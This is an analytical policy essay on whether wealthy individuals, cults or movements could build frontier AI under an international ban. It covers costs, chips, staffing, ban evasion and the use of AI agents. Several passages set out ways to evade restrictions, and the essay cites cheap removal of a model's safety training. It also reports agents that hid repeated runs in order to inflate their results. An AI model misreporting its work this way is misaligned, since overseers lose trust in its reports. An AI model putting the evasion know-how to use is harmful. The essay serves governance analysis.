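The two larger budgets also depend on somebody having enough chips to rent out. Voltage Park owns about 36,000 chips of various kinds and rents them out in linked clusters of up to 8,176. One of those clusters would be enough for a customer with $100 million, but a customer with $1 billion would need more chips than the company has. Somebody with $10 billion would probably have to build a data centre. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, so $10 billion would cover about a quarter of one.

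Even $10 billion is small by the standards of the leading companies. SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026). At that rate, it would spend $10 billion in about eight weeks.

Still, a few hundred people could probably raise $1 billion without selling most of what they own. Only a handful of outsiders seem able to train a frontier model now, so something other than lack of money stops most of these people. The group is also growing. Exame reports that the Forbes list gained 390 people in a year and that the number worth over $100 billion rose from 15 to 20. If methods improve at 3× a year, the slowest rate in Barnett's range, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 million in about two years, which is at most a tenth of the fortune of anyone on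 the list.

### Why a fortune is not a budget

Most very large fortunes consist of shares in one or two companies. Forbes valued these shares at their 1 March prices, according to Philenews' *Forbes* (2026). An owner who tried to sell billions of dollars' worth quickly would push the price down, lose some control of the company and, in many countries, owe tax on the gain. The valuations are also rough. Fortune reported in September 2026 that the research firm Altrata had counted just under 3,800 billionaires, worth a total of $15.1 trillion. That is more people than Forbes found, but a quarter less money.

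Elon Musk, who has the largest fortune, is a good example of the problem. Forbes put his fortune at $839 billion in March, and by June it had passed $1 trillion, according to BusinessStats' *How Many Billionaires Are There in the World?* (2026). Most of such a rise comes from higher share prices, and he can't use it to buy chips unless he sells shares or borrows against them.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, shows what would happen if Musk sold his shares or borrowed against them. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, but a share he sells or pledges as security for a loan normally becomes an ordinary share with one vote. The terms of the sale also barred existing shareholders, including Musk, from selling or newly pledging shares for a time without Goldman Sachs's consent, with some exceptions such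 as gifts. According to the filing, Musk had pledged 237,530 SpaceX shares against personal debts, out of more than six billion that he owned or could vote. The pledged shares were worth $32 million at the planned price of $135.

A would-be builder who borrows against shares will also face demands for more security if the shares fall, and an AI company's shares would presumably fall a long way if governments banned its main line of work. At least 86 people on the Forbes list owe their fortunes to AI, according to Exame. They know the most about the business, but a restraint agreement would make many of them much poorer as soon as it was announced.

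A billionaire who controls a company can usually spend more through it than from personal cash. Mark Zuckerberg owns far less than half of Meta but holds over half the votes, through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta reported about $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, roughly a third of Forbes's $222 billion estimate of his fortune, and he did not have to sell a share. He can't treat the money as his own, because Meta's directors have legal duties to the other shareholders and the company has to publish its accounts. But as long as the work is legal, shareholders who dislike his plans can do little except sell their shares.

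### Whose money was it?

The cases below show what private money has bought. None of the people involved has given any sign of wanting to defy a ban.

Jed McCaleb, who made his money in cryptocurrency, comes closest to a rich individual who bought the chips himself. Blocks and Files (2025) reports that the Navigation Fund, a nonprofit he backs, gave Voltage Park $500 million to buy chips and owns it outright. Dunya News' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips*, which carries a Reuters story, puts the number at 24,000 H100s. That number comes from Voltage Park's chief executive and is repeated in the company's own announcement, so there is no independent count. It is plausible, though, because it implies a price of about $21,000 per chip, below the $31,000 that Scher and colleagues give for a much smaller purchase.

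At 40% utilisation, 24,000 H100s could repeat a DeepSeek-V3-sized training run in four days and a GPT-4-sized run in 24 days, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 20 months. Instead of training such models, McCaleb's foundation set up a business to rent the chips cheaply to companies that couldn't get them elsewhere. Still, in 2023, during a shortage, one donor's foundation had bought enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year.

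Liang Wenfeng went further and built the model. He made his fortune with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he started with two classmates, and in 2023 he founded DeepSeek as an offshoot of the fund's AI research unit. High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. The cluster's rated speed was equal to that of about 3,000 H100s, the chip that followed the A100. Catenaa, a little-known news site, reports that DeepSeek ran entirely on High-Flyer's cash until 2026 and that the fund manages about $10 billion. Most of that money presumably belongs to clients, so Liang could draw only on the firm's fees and profits and his own savings, which were enough to produce DeepSeek-V3.

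They were apparently not enough to stay near the frontier. In 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, in a round of about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* reports that Liang himself supplied 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion). Few people have put so much of their own money into an AI company at once. The other investors had to agree not to sell for five years, and The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that only the Chinese state's AI fund got a vote.

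By November the company had raised roughly 100 billion yuan more, so Liang's 20 billion was about an eighth of the total from both rounds. He still kept control. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* reports that he owned 67.4% of the company. His $55 billion fortune consists almost entirely of DeepSeek shares, so he could not have paid for both rounds by himself.

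Musk's company xAI, which he founded in 2023, shows how much faster the work goes with outside money. According to Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, it built Colossus, a 100,000-chip data centre in Memphis, in 122 days, though such projects typically take three or four years. It then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) puts the capital spending of Musk's AI business at $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

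The money came from several places:

- **Investors.** In January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from backers including Fidelity, an American fund manager, and Qatar's state investment fund.
- **Tesla.** Musk's car company, of which he owns about a fifth, invested $2 billion in xAI, and Fortune reported in February 2026 that it had also sold xAI $430 million of batteries and related equipment the year before.
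- **Valor Equity Partners.** This investment firm leased computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three agreements. SpaceX's filing gives the payments over the lives of the leases, and they add up to $20.2 billion. Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board.
- **SpaceX.** It bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and paid in shares. SpaceX then planned to raise $75 billion by selling new shares to the public.

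SpaceX's auditor, PwC, treated the Valor leases as loans. Fortune reported in May 2026 that xAI's subsidiary sold chips to Valor and leased them back, which could have kept the debt out of the accounts. PwC decided that xAI had never given up control of the chips and made SpaceX record $9 billion of debt.

xAI is now one part of a public company with many other owners. Musk was due to keep more than 80% of the votes after the share sale, so he still decides what it builds.

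A builder with a famous name may not need a personal fortune. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Three months later, Reuters reported that the company had raised $1 billion with about ten employees and no product. It raised another $2 billion in 2025. The investors were betting on his record as a researcher and expected to make money if he succeeded. After a ban, nobody could offer investors that prospect of profit, because the company could not lawfully sell what it made.

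### What xAI's money did not buy

By late 2026, few could match xAI's computing capacity. Sacra ranks it second to Google among AI developers in the computing they own, but ranks its model, Grok, only fifth in adoption. The Decoder cites a survey of 100 heads of technology at large companies in which 78% used OpenAI and 44% used Anthropic, while xAI did not register. Semafor reports that an xAI investor told the Financial Times that "on its own, xAI is not that good".

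SpaceX also rents out computing capacity in the data centres. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing. Sriram reports that SpaceX makes most of its AI revenue by renting capacity to competitors, and that Grok has so far been less prominent than their products. If Grok had been as popular as ChatGPT or Claude, SpaceX would presumably have had less capacity to rent out.

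It is less clear why this happened. xAI started eight years after OpenAI and had few business customers. Its chatbot also caused a scandal by making sexualised images of real people, which led some countries to block it. A shortage of chips did not cause these problems, and more money would not have solved them quickly.

This evidence is less reassuring than it looks, though, because most of it is about customers, and someone who wants a dangerous system doesn't need any. A model can be fifth in popularity and still be very capable. DeepSeek and xAI both came close to the frontier within about two years of being founded, and each was controlled by one very rich founder. Both had legal suppliers and could recruit staff openly.

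### What a ban would take away

A ban would probably raise the price of chips, but finding a seller would matter more than the price. If H100s tripled in price on the black market to about $93,000 each, a builder with $100 million who spent half on chips and half on buildings, power and staff could buy about 540. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, those chips could do 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly seven times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. With $1 billion, the same split would allow more than three times the computing used to train GPT-4. A billionaire could therefore still afford to exceed the cap by a wide margin if people kept doing business with them.

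Most of those people have a lot to lose. Nvidia and the big cloud companies earn far more from lawful customers than one billionaire could pay them, and a cloud company can see when a customer keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. Banks would risk their licences. A lender such as Valor could not easily recover chips it had leased for a crime, and employees would have to weigh a high salary against the risk of prison. The billionaire might find a few people willing to take these risks, but he would need chips, money, a site and engineers at once, and any supplier he approached could report him.

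Governments have already restricted investment in AI on a smaller scale. In January 2025, the United States began barring its investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies, and Fortune reported in May 2026 that China was doing the same. DeepSeek still raised about 150 billion yuan that year because China had plenty of rich investors. A ban by one country therefore mainly changes where the money comes from. If the United States and China both enforced a restraint agreement, as Scher and colleagues propose, a builder would lose the two largest sources of money for AI.

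Billionaires are also easy to find. Their names are on company registers, other institutions keep the records of their shares, and their houses can't be moved. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze the assets of dozens of Russian businessmen within weeks. Roman Abramovich had to sell Chelsea Football Club, and the £2.5 billion from the sale went into a frozen account. Governments would have a stronger reason to act if they thought a private AI project might kill everyone.

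Companies that sell shares to the public are especially visible. SpaceX's filing lists dealings of over $120,000 with its directors, their families and their businesses, including the $0.5 million that xAI paid in 2024 to lease a property from one of Musk's companies. A private company or foundation discloses much less. This is one reason somebody with $2 billion in a private firm might worry inspectors more than somebody with $200 billion in a public one.

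### Moving away, or buying early

Some sanctioned Russians kept their yachts by sailing them to Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, which had not joined the sanctions. A would-be builder could similarly try to put a data centre in a country that had not joined restrictions on AI. A billion dollars is a lot of money to the government of a poor country, and it might buy land, electricity and a promise not to investigate.

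Even a friendly government could not supply everything. It would still have to import the chips from companies in countries that had joined the agreement, and few experts would want to move to the country. It would also endanger itself for the sake of one foreigner, since a small country could hardly resist the threat of force that supporters of a ban propose. The host might decide that it was safer to hand him over, or more profitable to take the data centre for itself, which would turn the billionaire's project into a state project.

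Buying early looks like the better plan. Governments would probably negotiate an agreement for months or years, and a builder could follow the talks in the news. During that time, the builder could legally sell shares, buy several thousand chips and prepay for electricity. High-Flyer's A100s kept working after the United States restricted their export, and a private stock of H100s would keep working after a ban. If better methods kept spreading, the same chips could also do more each year.

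This plan solves the problem of money but not of secrecy. Chip makers and dealers keep sales records, and an order for thousands of advanced chips is large enough to attract attention. A cautious buyer might spread the purchases across several companies, as Aum did with its laboratory equipment, but to train a large model he would later have to bring many of the chips together or link them over a network. He would also have to find engineers before the ban and persuade them to stay once the work became a crime. Governments could make this harder by requiring owners to register their chips as soon as talks on an agreement began, rather than when it came into force.

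## Could a movement or a cult staff it?

A movement or cult would have less money than most billionaires, but its members might keep working after the work became a crime. It could probably find enough people. Companies have trained strong models with fewer than 200 named contributors, and Aum had 1,700 full-time monks and nuns. Finding people who know how to train a large model would be much harder, because few have done it.

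### How big is a team?

AI companies often publish a list of contributors with a new model. Scher and colleagues counted the names on six of them:

| Model | Company | Named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |

The lists are only a rough guide to how many people a project needs. A company may credit somebody who helped for a week and leave out the technicians who kept the data centre running. DeepSeek's list includes people who labelled data or dealt with legal compliance. Still, the three Chinese companies got close to the frontier with teams of similar size, all much smaller than the American ones. MiniMax reported 385 employees in its share listing documents, about three-quarters of them in research and development.

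Some teams have been smaller still. xAI announced its launch in July 2023 with 12 founding members, including Musk, and released its first chatbot that November, though it kept hiring in the meantime. Meta's 2022 paper on OPT-175B, a model designed to match OpenAI's GPT-3, had only 19 authors. But GPT-3 was two years old by then, and Meta already owned the chips and employed people to maintain them.

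Twenty skilled people might therefore be enough to repeat an old result, while getting near the frontier seems to take about 150 to 200. A would-be builder with no customers could skip some of the usual work, such as making the model pleasant to talk to. But a group that hid its own chips would also need people to install, power and cool them.

### How many people could do it?

The six lists add up to 2,708 names. Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, publish too little to count, so Scher and colleagues estimate that all the top companies together have about 5,000 technical staff. They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to the work. David Luan, then the head of an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that he would hand the computing budget for a frontier model to fewer than 150 people.

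The numbers are far bigger under looser definitions. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and roughly a million work for companies that make AI chips or the machines and memory those chips depend on. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the people relevant to frontier research.

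Nobody knows how many of them would defy a ban. The table shows what two guesses would imply, taking "tens of thousands" as 30,000:

| Group | Size | If 1% would defy a ban | If 0.1% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to build a frontier model | Under 150 | 1 | 0 |
| Technical staff at top companies | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |
| People relevant to frontier research | 30,000 | 300 | 30 |
| Attendees at top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 | 70 |
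| Users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 8 million | 80,000 | 8,000 |

At 1%, there would be more than enough willing people for a team the size of DeepSeek's, but perhaps only one whom Luan would trust to lead it. These people would live in different countries and want different things. Someone who hopes machines will be humanity's worthy successors would have little reason to work with someone who wants to end all suffering by ending all life. A movement could recruit only the people who shared its belief, and they would be a small part of any number in the table.

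A ban would also put many experts out of work, and some of them would be angry. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for dealing with this. Several governments set it up in 1994 to pay former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. A similar programme for AI researchers would cost very little compared with their current pay, and would leave a would-be builder with fewer people to recruit.

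### What the papers leave out

Anyone can read how a modern language model works. Researchers have published the design of the Transformer, rules for dividing computing power between model size and training data, and software that spreads a training run across many chips. A competent programmer can use public code to train a tiny model in an afternoon. Large runs require several other skills that people mostly learn at work.

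One task is keeping the machines running. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, and its paper on the model records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. A single failure can stop the whole run because the chips constantly exchange results. Meta's software handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, but Meta wrote that software after years of running large clusters. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used, would stop about once a day. A small team could cope with that if someone on it knew what to do.

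The team must also work out why a run is going badly. When OPT-175B's errors suddenly jumped, Meta's engineers restarted from an earlier saved copy and made smaller adjustments to the weights. They published their logbook, so a beginner can follow many of their decisions. But bad data, a broken chip, a programming mistake or a poorly chosen setting can produce similar symptoms. A novice who settles on the wrong explanation could waste weeks of computing on a problem whose cause an experienced engineer may guess in an hour.

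Companies disclose less about their training data than about almost anything else. DeepSeek said how many tokens it used but little about where they came from. A would-be builder could start with large public collections of text, but it would still have to decide what to remove, what to repeat and how much computer code or mathematics to include. It would need a training run to test each choice.

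The rarest skill is probably judging which results from small experiments will hold at full size. A builder who only wanted to copy a published model would need less of it. But if an agreement capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a builder who stayed below the cap to avoid notice would need better methods to get further, and someone who could recognise them.

### What can belief buy?

No cult could match what AI companies pay top researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his description. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, for about $250 million over four years.

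Yet good researchers have often accepted less money to work on something they believed in. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, told Wired he had turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 64% at Meta, even though Meta was paying enormous sums.

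These cases don't show that experts would work for nothing, since OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a nonprofit. Staff at both companies also got prestige, legal work and, later, very valuable shares. A would-be builder under a ban could offer none of these and would also be asking people to risk prison.

Volunteer groups are a closer comparison. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of programmers on Discord, a chat service, who wanted to make a free equivalent of GPT-3. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights whose paper has 17 authors. The group believed it was then the largest model of its kind that anyone could download. They trained it on 96 chips provided by CoreWeave, a cloud company. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of what GPT-3 took. Two months later Google announced PaLM, which took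 more than forty times as much as GPT-NeoX-20B.

EleutherAI's run would cost about $80,000 at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. A cult could easily afford that, and the volunteers showed that people without a common employer can finish a real training run. But they never trained the full-sized copy of GPT-3 they had planned. Several members later took jobs at AI companies, and EleutherAI became a nonprofit with paid staff. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

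BigScience, a much larger collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, made BLOOM, also in 2022. The model was about the size of GPT-3 but was not at the frontier, despite the number of people involved. Many of the researchers volunteered, but the French state provided the supercomputer, and the company Hugging Face did much of the organising.

Nous Research grew out of another online group. Its best-known models, the Hermes series, mostly started from weights trained by Meta, so the volunteers did the post-training and skipped pretraining, the most expensive part. In 2025 it raised $50 million from Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. EleutherAI and Nous both became more like ordinary employers as they grew. An illegal movement would struggle to do the same, because it could not openly pay people, sign contracts or take an investor's money.

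### What secrecy costs a closed group

These volunteers could also recruit in public. A secret project has to approach people one at a time, and anyone who refuses may tell the police. Even if a recruiter chose well and one in five people said yes, recruiting 20 people would mean about 80 refusals. If each of those 80 had a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody did would be under 2% (0.95^80). A group could reduce this risk by recruiting only among old friends and committed members, but then it would have to rely on the skills they already had, as Aum did when it gave its bacteria to a man trained in viruses.

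Recruits could spend years learning the work. Machine learning is easier to practise in secret than most dangerous trades, since a small model needs only a few chips and harms nobody if it fails. A patient group could also send promising members to university, or to an AI company before a ban. They would become competent engineers, but those who had worked elsewhere would have seen other ways of running a laboratory and might be harder to control.

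A hidden group would also get no criticism from outside. EleutherAI discussed its work on a public server, where strangers could point out mistakes. A group in hiding can read other people's papers but can't ask the researchers who wrote them for help without revealing what it is doing. If its leader has announced that the machine will arrive on a certain date, members may be afraid to report that a run has failed.

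People leave even the most attractive projects. By February 2026 at least half of xAI's founders had left, but the company could replace them. A group of 20 that lost the only person who understood its cluster might have to stop. That person would also know where the chips were and who was using them, and might trade that information for immunity or a reward.

### Could AI agents replace the missing experts?

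An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. If agents could do the work of an experienced engineer, a group would need to recruit fewer people, and so fewer people could tell their families about the project.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this on two research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike what it has been given before. Human researchers had already written papers on both but had not published them, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, rented chips, and $3,000 to spend on using the model. The human researchers then graded the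 agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults on the rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, nearly all of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the human researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests, and then spent days refining what was left. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Those systems found many of the faults that the human experts later complained about, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests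 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research of this kind. Some of that development is raising a score that a computer can check, and agents are much better at that than at open-ended research. A would-be builder copying a known model would need the engineering more than original ideas, so the two rejections are less reassuring than they seem.

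CORE-Bench, a test that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes, provides some evidence on copying too. A model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But those papers came with code and data, and the leading AI companies no longer release either for their best models.

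Owen and Bye set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). They gave 3,000 chip-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked for a new post-training method. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, and Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text, but none of these models matched the original result. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

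Both agents also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. An experienced researcher can catch this by checking the records, but a cult without one might believe the report, as Aum's leaders believed Endo about his anthrax. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this sort in their tests, so it doesn't always happen.

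Large numbers of agents may be better at catching one another's mistakes. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed them and started a journal. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), gives scores from a blind comparison with human papers. The agents' work averaged 9.02 out of 10 for rigour, against 7.00 for the humans, but 7.05 for novelty, against 7.45.

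The judges in that comparison were also AI systems and may have rated writing like their own more highly. Most of the experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model, and people chose the topics and set the budgets. Even so, a closed group could use agents like these to get some of the criticism it lacks, if its leader would listen to it.

### What the companies say about their own agents

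OpenAI and Anthropic have made larger claims, which outsiders can't fully check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

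OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

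The results also varied by task:

| Task | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running trained models | 25% |

Monitoring a run is a skill people mostly learn on the job, so the 79% is encouraging for a would-be builder. OpenAI also reported in September that its agents were good at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems, and that one team had stopped holding help sessions for colleagues. But those agents worked in an established laboratory with tested code and experts nearby. A new group would have to build such a system before an agent could maintain it.

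The most important ideas still came mainly from people. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

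Anthropic says that Claude now writes most of its code, and that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the testing organisation METR, estimated from this that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that colleagues disagreed. METR (2026) was unconvinced by an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, because the sample was small and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

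Human review of AI-written code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A cult would hit the same bottleneck much sooner because it would have few people able to review the code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. People still set the direction in that scenario, so the 100 would have to know what to ask the AI to do.

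A survey in OpenAI's November update gives a more modest idea of how many people agents can replace. Researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The same trade would shrink a group the size of DeepSeek's from 199 people to about 120. The survey only measured opinions about a hypothetical trade, and the 120 would still include the experts. But Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have, and another year or two of similar progress could cut the number much further.

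### Staff that somebody else can withdraw

The best agents run on computers owned by AI companies or their cloud suppliers. Kirgis and colleagues bought access to Claude from Anthropic, and about two-thirds of the agents in the 936-agent experiment also used Claude models. The provider of such a model can read a customer's requests, refuse to help, close the account or call the police. A group training a forbidden model would have to send the provider thousands of messages about clusters, training code and failed runs.

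Customers can disguise their identity, at least for a while. MiniMax, for example, obtained millions of answers from Claude. But a builder that depended on a rented AI agent could lose most of its engineering capacity within hours if the provider cut off its access.

Heavy use of agents is also expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At that rate, 50 people working 250 days a year would use $30 million worth a year, about what Aum's sarin factory was worth. Most movements could not afford that, though a billionaire easily could.

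A group could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own chips. No provider could cut off its access, though the model would probably be weaker than the best rented ones. Scher warns that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if the systems are small enough to run on consumer hardware. A group with 20 good engineers and private copies of a capable agent could do work that now takes a much larger team, with far fewer people who might inform on it.

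## Could they obtain dangerous AI without training it from scratch?

A builder who obtains a finished model can skip the initial training, which is the most expensive and conspicuous part of the work. They could download a model whose weights are public, steal a private one, rely on allies inside a laboratory, or buy the laboratory. But a copied model starts out no more capable than the original, and improving it brings back many of the costs the builder hoped to avoid.

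### Why running a model takes so few chips

Running a finished model takes about two operations per active weight for every token it reads or writes, a third of what training takes. The number of tokens differs even more. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its owner would have to run about 44 trillion through the finished model to match the computing used in training, which would take more than 120 years at a billion tokens a day.

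Developers also want training to finish within months, so they spread it over the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett mentions. Someone who only runs the model can work more slowly and mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. Stored at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. Twenty-four H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold that with some room to spare. Renting the chips would cost $420,000 a year. Buying them would cost about $750,000 at the price Scher and colleagues give, which is one-fortieth of what Aum's sarin factory was worth.

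A small cluster can only do a small amount of work, though. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain. A cult with 24 chips might have an equally capable model but could not run millions of copies of it to do AI research.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

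The best open-weight models trail the best private ones by a few months. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many capability tests, found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a similar lag for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The lag looks longer in computer hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks, where it matched private models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did about as well as a model almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were fewer of them. Nobody was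 defending the simulated networks, so the results are also a poor guide to how these models would do against a well-protected company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates.

| Estimate | What the tests measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability | 3.4 months |
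| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

If a private model first met Barnett's test for dangerous AI in January, an open-weight model of similar ability could appear between April and August. A restraint agreement that took effect after that release would be too late to keep the capability out of private hands.

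But the lag may not stay so short. Two private models made a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI's figures do not cover an open-weight equivalent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest private models. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.) Some open-weight developers may also depend on the companies they are chasing. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's models, which means training on their answers. If he is right, Moonshot would find it harder to keep improving its models once Anthropic stopped improving its own.

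Someone who downloads a model still gets the benefit of a large training run for free. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly six times the limit for new training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, and would cost about $8 million in rented computing. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and, on a speculative estimate, took 86 times as much computing to train.

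### What can a builder change?

Removing a model's safeguards is usually cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with one chip and less than $200. Removing safeguards may not even be necessary, since AISI's testers found that refusals hardly hindered them.

A model stripped of its refusals may still lack the information needed to answer a dangerous question. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that a builder has to put the knowledge back. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 by filtering out information about biological weapons. Their models resisted relearning it through 300 million tokens of further training, although they could still use hazardous information supplied with the question. The models were small, and most companies say little about what they filter.

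Post-training can also make a model much more capable. Of the $5.576 million worth of computing DeepSeek used to train the original DeepSeek-V3, only about $10,000 went to post-training. It then used reinforcement learning to turn the V3 base model into DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering. The company put the extra computing at $294,000, or about 147,000 chip-hours, a sum many movements and cults could raise. R1 solved 80% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam, up from 39% for V3.

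That figure leaves out the experiments that led to the method and the salaries of the people who ran them. DeepSeek has since published the method, so an imitator would need fewer experiments, but would only catch up with the models of early 2025. Leading developers now spend far more at this stage. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

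Someone who has a capable model is therefore still a long way from improving it beyond the best existing systems. They can use it as it is with a few dozen chips and a competent engineer, but improving it that much requires new ideas, many experiments and enough chips to check the results at scale. The model might help with the research, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at choosing which ideas to pursue.

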